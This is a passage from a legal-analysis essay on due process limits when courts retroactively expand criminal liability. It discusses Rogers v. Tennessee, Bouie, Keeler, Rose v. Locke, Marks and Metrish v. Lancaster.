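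O'Connor admitted that Brennan's language was "expansive" but treated it as dictum. According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001), *Bouie* rested on established ideas of due process, above all a person's right to fair warning, in relation to penalties for conduct that had previously been innocent. O'Connor noted that in later decisions, such as *Lanier*, the Court had likewise considered fair warning without going through Chase's list.

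The *Rogers* reading of *Bouie* is reasonable. In the passage *Rogers* relied on, Brennan compared only an "unforeseeable" enlargement to an ex post facto law, and he needed nothing broader to reverse the students' convictions. Still, "dictum" is a slightly unfair label for a sentence that Brennan gave as the reason for his test. Scalia thought *Bouie* rested on another principle that Brennan had quoted, that the criminal law "must have existed when the conduct in issue occurred". On that reading, it does not matter whether a change was foreseeable. The facts of *Bouie* cannot settle which reading is right, because South Carolina's interpretation of "entry" was neither existing law nor foreseeable.

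O'Connor next held that the Due Process Clause does not incorporate Chase's categories. She thought that applying the Ex Post Facto Clause to courts through due process would bypass its text. She agreed with Rogers that both Clauses protect people from unfair surprise and vindictive uses of the law, but not that they must do so in the same way.

Scalia replied that his argument rested on what "due process" meant for a court, not on extending the Ex Post Facto Clause. He thought due process had never included the retroactive creation of crimes. In his view, the framers mentioned only legislatures in that clause because they did not believe judges could change the law. He complained that the majority had produced "a curious constitution that only a judge could love", in which unelected judges could retroactively turn an act into murder although elected representatives could not.

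Much of Scalia's dissent is historical. Blackstone, for instance, thought a judge could not alter the rule that a man may not inherit from his half-brother, even though nobody could see the point of it any longer. Scalia also examined the old maxim that when the reason for a law ceases, the law ceases too. The Tennessee Supreme Court had relied on a version of it when it wrote, "Where the reason fails the rule should not apply." Scalia found that Lord Coke, the seventeenth-century English judge, had used the maxim about abbots and mayors, who were exempt from the military service that came with their land. If they sold the land to an ordinary man, the exemption ended because the same rule now applied to different facts.

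O'Connor called this "beside the point" because judges in the 1790s had in practice refined the law as they decided cases, and due process did not stop them. Scalia acknowledged that some decisions of the period may have changed the law while pretending not to.

Scalia has the stronger argument if due process includes the limits that judges professed, but O'Connor does if their actual practice counts. One difficulty for Scalia is that courts at the framing could punish common-law crimes that no legislature had enacted and no earlier court had recognised. He explained that people then thought of such crimes as part of a natural law that had always existed. That may be how judges justified punishing them, but a defendant in 1790 who learned from his own trial that his act was a crime had no more warning than Rogers did, and arguably less.

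### Room for the common law to develop

O'Connor's more practical argument was that courts must be able to clarify or reconsider old decisions as new facts arise. The common law, she wrote, "presupposes a measure of evolution" that strict ex post facto rules do not allow.

That sentence and O'Connor's remark about the "substantial leeway" that courts need when they deal with defences and causation both match sentences in the 1997 article by Krent, a law professor, almost word for word. Krent was describing how courts behaved, and argued that they had made the promise of *Bouie* "largely illusory". O'Connor used the same words as a reason to let courts continue behaving that way.

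She concluded that Brennan's test "adequately serves the common law context as well", although he had written it for the interpretation of statutes.

Scalia answered that O'Connor had confused applying the law to new facts with changing it. A court that decides for the first time whether a houseboat is a dwelling is applying the law, and he had no objection to that. But if the court accepts that its earlier cases correctly held that a houseboat is not a dwelling, then overrules them and convicts a man who stole from one last year, it has changed the law after he acted. Scalia thought the Tennessee judges had done the same when they acknowledged a valid rule under which Rogers was not guilty of murder, abolished it, and upheld his conviction.

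The distinction is sound, and it answers most of O'Connor's worry about paralysing the common law. Courts could still apply old rules to new situations and abolish outdated ones for the future, as several had already done with the year-and-a-day rule. In *People v. Stevenson* (1982), which Krent describes, the Michigan Supreme Court abolished the rule but thought it would be "nothing if not erratic" to revive a prosecution that the rule had barred almost five years earlier. Rogers would not have gone free if Tennessee had followed Michigan, since he was asking for a conviction for attempted murder.

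Scalia's rule would be fairly easy to get around, though, and would give judges a reason to be less frank about what they are doing. He would have let a court declare an earlier decision mistaken and apply the correction retroactively, so long as it satisfied *Bouie*'s notice requirement. Connecticut's highest court had held in the 1980s that the year-and-a-day rule was never part of that state's common law. If the Tennessee judges had said the same about their state, Scalia would have lost his main objection, although Rogers would have had no more notice on the day of the stabbing than he actually did.

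### Warning of the law, or warning of a change

The most important disagreement in the case is over what a defendant must have been warned about. O'Connor asked whether Rogers could have foreseen that a court would abolish the rule. Scalia wrote that *Bouie* and the later cases meant warning of what the crime was at the time of the offence, and never "fair warning that the law might be changed".

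Scalia tested the foreseeability argument with a hypothetical about legislation. In it, Congress has passed a bill creating a new crime, and the President whose administration proposed it has yet to sign it. Everyone knows it will become law, but the Ex Post Facto Clause still protects anyone who acts before the President signs. Scalia asked why applying a predictable change retroactively should be any fairer when a court makes the change.

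Some real cases come close to this. Krent points out that Florida's legislature had repeatedly rewritten its early-release credits before the change at issue in *Lynce*, so that change was arguably foreseeable, yet Florida still lost. Bills for federal sentencing guidelines had been before Congress since 1975 and were widely covered in the press, but nobody suggests that this publicity would have allowed Congress to apply the guidelines to crimes already committed.

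O'Connor did not directly answer the pending-bill example. She said Scalia was trying to reopen a settled question, because the Ex Post Facto Clause does not apply to courts. That is true, but his point was about the meaning of fair warning, and I think her reading of it is stretched.

Brennan's test compares a new ruling with law "expressed" before the conduct, which does not include predictions about what judges will do next. Krent had noticed that if a change is foreseeable whenever people have reason to know that judges change their minds, then people have less protection the more often judges do so.

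None of this shows that Rogers was treated unfairly. When he stabbed Bowdery, he had notice that he would be guilty of murder if Bowdery died within a year and a day. He lacked warning only that a later death would also count. It is hard to imagine that difference affecting anyone's decision to stab a man. O'Connor came close to this point when she agreed that due process forbids punishing conduct that was not criminal when it occurred, but said that this had not happened to Rogers.

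But that reasoning would let a court raise the grade of almost any serious offence after the fact, since the offender always knew that he was committing some crime. Chase's second category exists to stop legislatures from doing this. Scalia described Rogers as a man convicted of murder for what was "only manslaughter" at the time. Murder is a greater crime than either manslaughter or attempted murder, but attempted murder is probably the better label for what Rogers did, because a Tennessee court had described the rule in 1974 as a condition of any "punishable homicide".

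### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Even on O'Connor's view of fair warning, the evidence had to show that the rule's abolition was foreseeable in May 1994. She looked first at the other states. The Tennessee Supreme Court had counted 22 jurisdictions that had dropped the rule in some way.

| How the rule ended | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| The legislature abolished it | California, Maryland, Missouri, Washington |
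| A court held that a new criminal code had left it out | Georgia, Illinois, New York, Oregon |
| The legislature repealed a statute that contained it | Colorado, Delaware, North Dakota, Utah |
| A court abolished it for future cases only | District of Columbia, Massachusetts, Michigan, New Jersey, New Mexico, North Carolina, Rhode Island |
| A court abolished it and applied the change to the defendant | Ohio, Pennsylvania |
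| A court abolished it, and the Tennessee judges did not say from when | Florida |

Rogers objected that Brennan had given little weight to other states' decisions in *Bouie*. O'Connor answered that Brennan was discussing the meaning of a statute, while the year-and-a-day rule was common law. The distinction has some force. North Carolina's view of the word "entry" was little guide to the meaning of a South Carolina statute, but the year-and-a-day rule was the same English rule everywhere, and if medicine had made it obsolete in Michigan, it had done so in Tennessee too. O'Connor accepted that nobody has to learn the common law of all fifty states, but thought the trend toward abolition was "surely relevant".

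Scalia replied that the trend was against courts abolishing the rule retroactively. In 19 of the 22 jurisdictions, the change came from a legislature or applied only to future cases. A lawyer who had studied all of them in 1994 might well have predicted that Tennessee would drop the rule, but not that it would do so for stabbings that had already happened. He also questioned why states that had not recently considered the rule should be ignored.

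The Tennessee judges also overstated the trend a little. They wrote that every court to face the issue squarely had abolished the rule, but their own footnote names Maryland's highest court as an exception. That court declined to abolish the rule in 1985 and left the matter to the legislature, which abolished it soon afterwards. The judges' count includes an Illinois decision from 1995, after the stabbing, and under *Bouie*, only law expressed before the conduct counts. The Illinois decision concerned an older criminal code, so the trend survives without it.

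O'Connor also relied on how outdated the rule was, and so used "indefensible" differently from Brennan. He had asked whether earlier law supported the new reading, while she also gave weight to whether the change was a good idea. Scalia pointed out that many elements of old crimes are relics, such as the requirement of "breaking" in burglary or of carrying the goods away in larceny. He asked whether courts could now abolish all of those retroactively, and O'Connor's opinion does not make clear why they could not.

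She thought the Tennessee cases were "perhaps most important". Reported decisions had mentioned the rule three times.

The first was *Percer v. State* (1907), in which the state supreme court quoted the rule from a textbook while reversing a murder conviction. A grand jury had indicted Percer on 6 July 1906, and the only witness to address the date of death thought the victim had died some time in July, without giving a day or a year. The court reversed partly because the evidence did not show that the death came before the indictment, and it did not mention the year-and-a-day rule again. In *Cole v. State* (1974), a case about a fatal drag race, the appeals court recited the rule although nobody disputed the date of death. In *Ruane*, the victim had died within ten days of the shooting, so the rule could not have helped the defendant even if it had still existed.

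At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court, Rogers's lawyer, Mr Ward, argued that the passage in *Percer* was not dictum because, without a clear date of death, the evidence failed to satisfy either requirement. He was right about the evidence, since a witness who cannot give the year of death cannot prove that the victim died within a year and a day. But the 1907 court based its decision only on the date of the indictment, so O'Connor was entitled to treat the passage as dictum.

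Justice O'Connor was probably correct that all three mentions of the rule were dicta, but that does not make them evidence of a coming change. *Ruane* came after the stabbing, as she acknowledged, so a lawyer could have read only the other two decisions on 5 May 1994. Both stated the rule as law and expressed no doubt about it.

O'Connor called the rule a principle "in name only" because no Tennessee court had ever enforced it. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because if prosecutors respected the rule, they would not bring the murder cases in which a court could have enforced it. Rhode Island's highest court had suggested that the rule lasted so long because the question came up so rarely.

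The majority's best evidence from Tennessee law was the 1989 Act, which expressly abolished common-law defences. The Tennessee judges had relied on it, but O'Connor hardly did. A careful lawyer could have read the Act before the stabbing and told a client that the year-and-a-day rule might already be gone. Scalia would have said that this showed only that the law was uncertain, and that Tennessee's highest court, which has the final say on Tennessee law, had since confirmed that the rule was in force. He accused the majority of assuming that "a large number of almost-valid arguments makes a solid case".

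### Breyer and Stevens

Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with O'Connor that retroactivity should depend on fairness, not on theories about whether judges make or find law. He also accepted the "unexpected and indefensible" test but thought Tennessee had failed it. He joined only the second part of Scalia's dissent, on the evidence, and wrote that Rogers had no fair warning that the courts would abolish the rule or apply the change to him.

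Counting Justice Breyer, six justices accepted the test, so *Rogers* is firm authority for it, but only five thought that the abolition of the rule satisfied it.

Justices John Paul Stevens and Thomas joined all of Scalia's dissent, but Stevens added a paragraph distancing himself from its historical argument. He thought it did not much matter whether people stopped believing that judges only declare the law before 1800 or after it. He was troubled that the majority had undervalued the "threat to liberty" in any retroactive change to criminal law.

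### Whether courts deserve more freedom than legislatures

If judges can surprise people as badly as legislators can, holding judges to a looser standard needs a justification. O'Connor took one from *James v. United States* (1961). A court has less "opportunity for discrimination" than a legislature because it can act only by "construing existing law in actual litigation" and cannot seek out people to punish. Rogers had argued that state judges may face the same political pressures as legislators. Scalia thought the comparison irrelevant because the injustice to the person convicted is the same.

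Krent had examined this claim before the case arose and found points for and against it. O'Connor saw a safeguard in the requirement that a court wait for someone to bring it a case, but the requirement also creates a danger, because by then police and prosecutors have already picked out the defendant and the judge knows who will suffer from a new reading. A legislature, by contrast, usually writes for a class of people. Krent thought that a court "may well be more influenced by the specifics of a particular case" and might be tempted to bend the law to reach an especially unpleasant offender.

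Krent found a different explanation more convincing, though not overwhelming. Legislators gain votes and contributions by being harsh to unpopular groups, and people facing criminal penalties have little political influence to resist. Judges have less to gain. This difference is real but greatest for federal judges, and *Bouie* and *Rogers* both came from state courts. Krent noted that state judges are more answerable to majority opinion and arguably pose a greater risk of vindictive decisions.

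Kahan's *Some Realism About Retroactive Criminal Lawmaking* sets out the standard case for banning retroactive criminal laws, which is that people need notice to run their own lives and that officials should not be free to punish whatever they happen to think criminal. Kahan reports these claims without endorsing them, and Krent describes the article as a critique of them. Both reasons apply to judges as much as to legislators, so in the argument over *Rogers* they do not support a looser standard for courts.

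Krent also doubted that notice explains much in practice. Few offenders read statutes, let alone old cases, and he saw little reason to protect a person's reliance on a gap in the law when the conduct is plainly wrong. He thought *Bouie* worked better as a rough check against judicial spite. If people could have predicted a ruling, the judge is less likely to have invented it to target one defendant.

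On that view, *Rogers* looks quite defensible. Nothing suggests that the Tennessee judges had anything against Rogers. They abolished a rule that courts across the country had called obsolete, for reasons that would apply to any killer whose victim died more than a year and a day after the attack. O'Connor used similar language when she said that the test guards against "vindictive or arbitrary judicial lawmaking". But a test that screens out spite does not guarantee fair warning, because a court acting in good faith can still convict a person of a crime that his act did not amount to when he committed it.

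Few *Bouie* claims succeed. Krent counted published decisions from three years and found two successful claims in 1976, three in 1986 and two in 1996, excluding the appeals-court ruling in *Lanier* that the U.S. Supreme Court soon overturned. Defendants had raised such claims in 26 reported cases in 1996. Successful ex post facto challenges numbered at least 11 in 1986 and 23 in 1996. Krent called the survey imperfect, and it does not show how many ex post facto challenges failed, so the success rates cannot be fairly compared. One *Bouie* claim that failed was in *State v. Mummey* (1994), where a Montana man had beaten someone outside a bar, partly with a pair of tennis shoes. The state's highest court held that the shoes were a "weapon" and that he should have foreseen this.

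## Four American cases on either side of the line: Keeler, Rose, Marks and Metrish

*Bouie* concerned a precise statute, and *Rogers* a judge-made rule that appeared in no statute. More often, a defendant is charged under a loosely worded statute that courts have interpreted for years, and people have to read those decisions as well as the text to know what it covers. This section discusses four such cases, two of which defendants won. Each raises the same questions: how the statute was worded, how earlier decisions had interpreted it, what changed, and whether the change could apply to someone who had already acted.

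### Keeler: whether a fetus is a "human being"

Robert and Teresa Keeler obtained a provisional divorce decree in September 1968. Teresa was pregnant by another man and hid it from Robert. According to evidence at a preliminary hearing, Robert blocked her car on a mountain road in Amador County, California, on 23 February 1969 and saw that she was pregnant. He said, "I'm going to stomp it out of you", shoved his knee into her abdomen and hit her in the face several times. Surgeons delivered the fetus stillborn, with a severely fractured skull. It weighed five pounds, and experts thought it would have had a 75 to 96 per cent chance of surviving a premature birth that day.

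Prosecutors charged Keeler with murder and with assaulting and injuring his wife. He asked the California Supreme Court to stop the murder charge before trial, and five of the seven judges voted to do so in *Keeler v. Superior Court* on 12 June 1970.

The Penal Code defined murder as "the unlawful killing of a human being, with malice aforethought". It did not say when someone becomes a human being, and many people would use that term for a fetus two months from birth. The text therefore did not plainly favour Keeler in the way that "entry" had favoured the students in *Bouie*.

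Justice Stanley Mosk looked at what the words had meant to the legislators who chose them. California had taken its definition from an 1850 statute. By then the common law had long treated the killing of a child as murder only if the child had been born alive. Sir Edward Coke had stated the rule in the seventeenth century, and English judges repeated it in trials for killing newborns in the 1830s and 1840s. New York and at least five other states had made killing a fetus a separate crime. California's first legislature borrowed much of its criminal law from New York and included a section on abortion, but it did not adopt the separate crime of killing a fetus.

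In 1872 the state carried the definition of murder into its new Penal Code. The commissioners who drafted the code wrote in a note that a child in the womb "is not a 'human being' within the meaning of that term" in the murder section. The note is unusually direct evidence of what the section meant, because the drafters had considered the same question that arose in Keeler's case almost a century later and had answered it in his favour.

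The prosecution had some support from a California decision, *People v. Chavez* (1947). A woman had given birth alone over a toilet, and the baby bled to death through its untied umbilical cord. An appeal court upheld her manslaughter conviction, holding that a viable child, one able to survive outside the womb, was already a human being while "in the process of being born". The judges also remarked that a child changes little between the moment before birth and the moment after. Mosk limited *Chavez* to cases where birth had begun, and Mrs Keeler's had not.

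No court had changed the law when Keeler attacked his wife. The prosecution asked the judges to change it because modern medicine had made it likely that a fetus of that age would live, an argument that resembles the medical one against the year-and-a-day rule in *Rogers*. Mosk accepted the medical claim but saw two obstacles to changing the law.

The first reason was that California has no common-law crimes. Under its Penal Code, an act is criminal only if the code or another enactment makes it so, and for the judges to extend the murder section would be "to rewrite the statute under the guise of construing it". This reason does not depend on retroactivity, so it would equally have protected a man who attacked a pregnant woman the day after the decision.

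The second obstacle was *Bouie*. Even if the court had the power to adopt the new reading, Mosk wrote, it could apply that reading only to later conduct. Brennan had remarked in *Bouie* that fair warning mattered especially because the students had done nothing immoral, which could not be said of Keeler. Mosk answered that due process "extends to violent as well as peaceful men". He also pointed out that Keeler could well have believed he was committing a different crime, since California's abortion statute, which carried two to five years in prison, covered violence intended to cause a miscarriage.

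Acting Chief Justice Burke dissented, joined by Justice Sullivan. He thought it absurd to suppose that Keeler had consulted Coke before attacking his wife, and asked whether Keeler could "really claim" to be surprised that a viable five-pound child was a human being. His more original argument was that medicine can change what "human being" means at the beginning of life, just as it can at the end. Doctors can now revive people who would have been pronounced dead in 1850, and Burke argued that no court would acquit someone who killed an apparently drowned child merely because the child would once have counted as a corpse.

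That is a good argument about how to interpret old statutes, but it is weaker evidence that Keeler had warning. The notes to the Penal Code included a statement that an unborn child was not a human being, but no such statement about a drowned child. Burke had a stronger argument in *Chavez*, which he thought had anticipated the new reading 23 years earlier. A lower appeal court had relied on *Chavez* to let the murder charge against Keeler go ahead, but that decision came after the attack.

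The legislature responded within months by amending the definition of murder to cover the killing of "a human being, or a fetus", with an exemption for abortions to which the mother consented. As legislation, the amendment could apply only to later killings.

The amendment did not define "fetus," and legislators had rejected a proposal to require at least 20 weeks of gestation. From 1976 California's intermediate courts held that the fetus had to be viable. The California Supreme Court first ruled on the point in *People v. Davis* (1994). In March 1991 Robert Davis had shot a woman who would not hand over her purse, and the next day her fetus, at 23 to 25 weeks, was stillborn. Chief Justice Lucas wrote in the lead opinion that the intermediate courts had been wrong. He noted that the statute did not mention viability and concluded that it covered any fetus past the embryonic stage, which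 ends at seven or eight weeks.

But the court did not apply this reading to Davis. Every earlier decision on the question had required viability, so Lucas considered the change unforeseeable under *Bouie*. Under the old rule, the trial judge should have told the jury that the fetus had to be "normally capable" of living outside the womb, but he had told them that a possibility of survival was enough. No medical witness thought survival probable, and the defence expert put the chances at 2 or 3 per cent. Davis therefore avoided the murder conviction, but not those for assault and robbery.

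### Rose v. Locke: when courts had already chosen the broad reading

In *Keeler* and *Davis*, the due process claims succeeded because earlier law had given the statute a narrower meaning than its words required. The claim in *Rose v. Locke* (1975) failed because the state's courts had already rejected a narrow meaning.

Tennessee punished "crimes against nature, either with mankind or any beast" with five to fifteen years in prison, but the statute did not list the acts it covered. Locke got into a neighbour's flat late at night by asking to use the telephone, produced a butcher knife and twice forced her to submit to cunnilingus. The Tennessee courts convicted him under the statute and sentenced him to five to seven years. He argued that the statute did not cover this act or, if it did, was too vague to give him notice.

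The phrase originally referred to anal intercourse, and American courts had disagreed about what else it included. In *Fisher v. State* (1955), Tennessee's highest court applied the statute to fellatio, oral sex performed on a man, and rejected the "narrow restrictive definition" that some other states used. In 1959 it quoted with approval a 1938 Maine decision under which a similar statute covered "all unnatural copulation". Maine's courts had applied their statute to cunnilingus in 1950, but no Tennessee court had applied Tennessee's statute to it before Locke's case.

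A federal appeals court ruled for Locke because it could find no earlier Tennessee decision about the same act. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in an unsigned opinion without hearing argument. The majority said that if fair warning always required an earlier case on the same facts, states could hardly ever prosecute under the broader of two reasonable readings of a new statute. It added that a person who wanted to know what "crimes against nature" meant could have looked it up, because Tennessee's decisions had made clear that its courts favoured the broad reading and would apply it "when such a case arose".

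On this basis the majority distinguished *Bouie*, where the statute's precise wording had seemed to exclude the students' conduct. Nothing in Tennessee's statute or decisions suggested that Locke's acts fell outside the statute. The state had adopted its broad reading in the 1950s, and his conviction was a new application of it.

Justice Brennan, who had written *Bouie*, dissented, joined by Justice Marshall. He argued that the majority had reversed the test by asking whether anything gave the defendant notice that his conduct was not criminal, when it should have asked whether the law gave him notice that it was. He also objected to the majority's use of Maine law. Tennessee's judges had cited Maine's 1938 decision, which concerned fellatio, but had twice failed to cite the later one on cunnilingus. Brennan thought a careful reader might infer that Tennessee did not accept the later decision.

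Brennan was right about the wording of the test, and a rule that required defendants to find proof of their innocence in the law reports would be hard to reconcile with *Bouie*. His argument from silence is less convincing, because *Fisher* and the 1959 decision both concerned fellatio and the judges had no need to cite a case about another act. The majority also did not have to rely on Maine as heavily as he suggested, because Tennessee's highest court had said it rejected the narrow definition.

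Justice Stewart also dissented. He cited *Stephens v. State*, a 1972 Tennessee decision that he thought supported the opposite inference and that the majority did not discuss. He added that the state could, and probably should, have prosecuted Locke for aggravated assault and battery. That alternative bears on how harsh the ruling was to Locke. But the statute did not mention force, and the Court's reasoning would apply equally to consenting partners, who had far more reason to wonder whether their conduct was a crime.

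### Marks: the same statute, two tests for obscenity

A federal statute made it a crime to transport any "obscene, lewd, lascivious, or filthy" book or film between states for sale. The First Amendment limited this broad wording to material that was obscene in the constitutional sense. The U.S. Supreme Court's test for obscenity therefore determined whom the government could convict, and the Court changed that test in 1973.

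Prosecutors accused a group of film distributors of breaking the statute up to 27 February 1973. The U.S. Supreme Court announced the new test in *Miller v. California* on 21 June. The distributors' trial began in October, and the judge told the jury to use the new test. The distributors wanted the older one, from *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966), and their appeal led to the Court's decision in *Marks et al. v. United States* (1977).

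Both tests had three parts, and the government had to establish all of them.

| Part | *Memoirs* (1966) | *Miller* (1973) | Whom the change helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual appeal | The "dominant theme" of the material as a whole "appeals to a prurient interest in sex" | The "average person, applying contemporary community standards", would find that the work as a whole "appeals to the prurient interest" | Neither side, on its face |
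| Offensiveness | The material is "patently offensive" because it affronts contemporary community standards on portraying sex | The work shows, "in a patently offensive way", sexual conduct "specifically defined by the applicable state law" | Defendants |
| Value | The material is "utterly without redeeming social value" | The work as a whole "lacks serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value" | Prosecutors |

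"Prurient" roughly means lustful in an unhealthy way. The first part changed little, and its phrase about the average person came from *Roth v. United States* (1957).

*Miller* changed almost every word of the third part of the test in the government's favour. "Utterly without" became "lacks", so a small amount of value no longer protected a film. "Social value", which could mean almost any benefit to the public, became four named kinds of value, and the value had to be "serious". Jurors also had to judge the value of the work as a whole. Suppose a distributor's film interrupts its sex scenes with a few minutes of sincere but banal advice about contraception. Under *Memoirs*, the advice might well have saved the film, but a jury applying *Miller* could decide that the film as a whole had no serious value. The Court in *Miller* said that the old wording placed on prosecutors "a burden virtually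 impossible to discharge".

*Miller* changed the second part of the test in defendants' favor by requiring a legislature or court to specify the sexual conduct whose portrayal it forbade, which *Memoirs* had not done.

The appeals court avoided the retroactivity problem by concluding that the *Memoirs* test had never become law, because no more than three justices had ever endorsed it at one time. It compared *Miller* with *Roth* instead and found that the law had barely changed. Justice Lewis Powell accepted the count of three, but wrote that when no majority of the Court agrees on a reason, its holding is the position of those who supported the result "on the narrowest grounds". In *Memoirs*, two other justices would have protected all obscene material, and a third everything except hard-core pornography. The three-justice test was narrower than either position, so it was the law. Every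 federal appeals court that had considered the question before *Miller* had treated it that way.

The U.S. Supreme Court then held that the distributors were entitled to the old third part of the test, so the jury had to acquit unless it found the films "utterly without redeeming social value". Four justices disagreed in separate opinions about a new trial, but all nine accepted this point, which the government had conceded.

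Powell admitted that *Marks* was "not strictly analogous" to *Bouie*, because the obscenity statute had always been sweeping. But the statute could not be read as broadly as it was worded, so the Court's decisions had set its real limits, and *Miller* had moved one of them. In a footnote he distinguished *Rose* because the broad reading there "did not upset a previously established narrower construction". This is probably the clearest way to separate the two cases, since both statutes were vague on their face. The distributors in *Marks* had an authoritative narrowing decision in force when they acted, while Locke could point only to the lack of a decision on his particular act.

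Powell also reaffirmed a statement from *Hamling v. United States* (1974) that any constitutional principle in *Miller* "which would serve to benefit" defendants must apply to them. The government therefore had to prove that the distributors' films were obscene under both tests.

The distributors were entitled to both the old third part and the new second part, for different reasons. They kept the old third part because they had relied, or could have relied, on it when they shipped the films. They gained the new second part because the Constitution did not allow anyone to be convicted without it, and a court normally applies its current view of the Constitution to the case in front of it. Fair warning does not prevent this, because a defendant does not need advance notice that he will be acquitted.

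In *Hamling*, the defendants argued that their convictions were unfair under *Bouie* because the new second part of the test required a list of forbidden portrayals, and none had existed when they acted. The Court rejected this argument because the requirement had not made anything criminal that was lawful before, and a defendant can complain under *Bouie* only about a change that widened his liability.

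The limit on judicial enlargement is thus one-sided. A court may not apply an unforeseeable change against someone who has already acted, but it may apply an equally unforeseeable change in his favour, just as the ex post facto ban lets legislatures soften the law. *Bouie* does not itself require courts to give defendants the benefit of every lenient ruling. In *Marks*, that requirement came from the First Amendment principles announced in *Miller*.

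### Metrish: a defence that disappeared between two trials

Burt Lancaster, a former police officer with a long history of severe mental illness, shot and killed his girlfriend in the car park of a Michigan shopping plaza. He admitted the killing but relied in part on a defence of diminished capacity. This defence allowed a legally sane defendant to offer evidence that mental illness had kept him from forming the particular intent that a crime required. First-degree murder in Michigan had to be "willful, deliberate, and premeditated", so a defendant who succeeded would be guilty only of a lesser offence.

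The dates matter more in this case than in any of the others.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1973 | Michigan's intermediate Court of Appeals first recognises the defence |
| 1975 | The legislature passes a detailed statute on insanity and mental illness that does not mention diminished capacity |
| 1978 | The Court of Appeals rules that the defence falls within the statute's definition of insanity |
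| 23 April 1993 | Lancaster kills his girlfriend |
| 1994 | A jury hears the defence and convicts him of first-degree murder |
| 2001 | The Michigan Supreme Court rejects the defence in *People v. Carpenter* |
| 2003 | A federal appeals court rules for Lancaster because the prosecutor had removed a potential juror on grounds of race |
| 2005 | The judge at his second trial follows *Carpenter*, excludes the defence and convicts him again |
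| 2012 | The federal appeals court rules that he should have a new trial with the defence |
| 20 May 2013 | The U.S. Supreme Court reverses, 9–0 |

*Carpenter* was a surprising case in which to end the diminished-capacity defence, because Carpenter had challenged only the burden of proof. The legislature had amended the 1975 statute in 1994 to make defendants prove insanity, and the trial judge had made Carpenter prove diminished capacity as well. Michigan's highest court held that he could not use the defence at all. It read the 1975 statute as an "all or nothing" scheme, under which a defendant who was mentally ill but not legally insane could be found "guilty but mentally ill" and could not use evidence of his illness to reduce the crime.

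When Lancaster appealed after his second trial, the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled that *Carpenter* had not changed the law, because in that case the state's highest court was interpreting an unambiguous statute for the first time. This reasoning is close to the old theory that judges only declare what the law has always been. It is also odd coming from the Court of Appeals, which had read the statute the other way for more than twenty years.

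Lancaster then asked a federal court for a writ of habeas corpus, an order that tests whether the state is holding a prisoner lawfully. Under a 1996 federal statute, a state prisoner must show that the state court applied "clearly established" federal law unreasonably, not just that it was wrong about the Constitution. Only the holdings of the U.S. Supreme Court count as clearly established, and the error must be plain "beyond any possibility for fairminded disagreement".

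In *Metrish v. Lancaster* (2013), Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that Lancaster had not met this standard, and called the case "a far cry from" *Bouie*. South Carolina's judges in *Bouie* had stretched a narrow statute beyond its words, while Michigan's had rejected a defence because they reasonably found no basis for it in a statute on the subject.

*Rogers* was closer to Lancaster's case, and Ginsburg conceded that his claim was "arguably less weak" than the one that had failed there. Diminished capacity was still in use as a defence. The Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal statutes, contained a version of it, and the American Bar Association had reported in 1989 that most states allowed such evidence in at least some circumstances. The defence also had more support in Michigan than the year-and-a-day rule had in Tennessee, where that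 rule had appeared only in dicta. Michigan's Court of Appeals had applied diminished capacity repeatedly, its supreme court had referred to it in passing, and the state bar had included it in its model jury instructions.

But Ginsburg thought these differences were not enough to help Lancaster. *Rogers* had allowed a retroactive change to an obsolete rule without holding that only obsolete rules could be changed retroactively. She wrote that the Court had never found a due process violation where a state's highest court, ruling on a question for the first time, rejected consistent lower-court decisions because of its "reasonable interpretation of the language of a controlling statute". Fair-minded judges could therefore conclude that *Carpenter* was not "unexpected and indefensible".

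### What a habeas ruling can prove

The U.S. Supreme Court had agreed to consider whether the end of the defence was "unexpected and indefensible", and whether the Michigan court's decision was so plainly wrong that Lancaster deserved habeas relief. Ginsburg answered the second question and left the first open, a result that a headline on SCOTUSblog's *Metrish v. Lancaster* (2013) page aptly describes as "Saying little on retroactivity".

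*Metrish* is therefore weak evidence of what due process allows. It establishes only that a reasonable court could have reached the Michigan court's result, not that the result was right. Although the state prisoner lost in both cases, *Rose* is a much stronger precedent. It also began with a habeas petition, but the Court decided it two decades before the 1996 statute and ruled directly on whether Locke had fair warning.

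*Davis* helps show the limits of *Metrish*. In *Davis*, the California Supreme Court ruled on the meaning of "fetus" for the first time, relying on the statute's words and rejecting a consistent line of lower-court decisions. Ginsburg described Lancaster's case in nearly the same terms. Yet the California court considered its new reading unforeseeable and did not apply it to Davis. *Davis* did not help Lancaster, because a state court's decision cannot clearly establish federal law for this purpose.

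That California's intermediate courts had limited the crime itself, while Michigan's had recognised a defence, seems a weak basis for distinguishing the two cases. Diminished capacity worked by disproving the intent that first-degree murder required, so abolishing it also made it easier to convict someone of that crime. If another state abolished the defence today and a defendant raised *Bouie* on direct appeal, the judges could follow *Davis* without contradicting the holding in *Metrish*.

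*A Unanimous Supreme Court Ruling Underscores the Limits of Habeas Corpus* (Justia Verdict, 2013) took the decision as a sign of how far habeas corpus had shrunk. The justices had unanimously refused relief while acknowledging that Michigan might have violated Lancaster's right to due process. The criticism is fair as far as the remedy goes. Federal judges who review state convictions mainly under this standard will seldom have to decide whether a change was foreseeable, so the law on that question will develop slowly.

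Lancaster's loss is harder to assess. The jury in 1994 heard his evidence of diminished capacity and convicted him anyway, so he had one chance to use the defence that existed when he acted. But the prosecutor's conduct made that trial unconstitutional. Lancaster was entitled to a new trial, and when he got it he could no longer raise the defence.

### Later changes to judge-made rules and statutes

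The Tennessee Supreme Court (2024) has since abolished another old rule, under which a jury could not convict on an accomplice's testimony without other evidence to support it. According to a separate opinion in the case, Tennessee was the only state whose judges had created such a rule, although sixteen others had one by statute or court rule. The majority relied largely on this isolation and called the rule "effectively 'obsolete' in a common law context", much as the judges in *Rogers* had described the year-and-a-day rule.

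Unlike the year-and-a-day rule, the accomplice rule concerned how much proof the state needed, which is the subject of Chase's fourth category. A legislature that dropped such a requirement for past crimes would have an ex post facto problem, but after *Rogers* a court doing the same need only satisfy the more flexible *Bouie* test.

The separate opinion also discussed retroactivity, which it defined partly by whether a ruling applies to the parties before the court and to pending cases. The date of the conduct matters most for fair warning, although that definition is sensible for managing a court's business. *Carpenter* was decided eight years after the shooting and four years before Lancaster's second trial.

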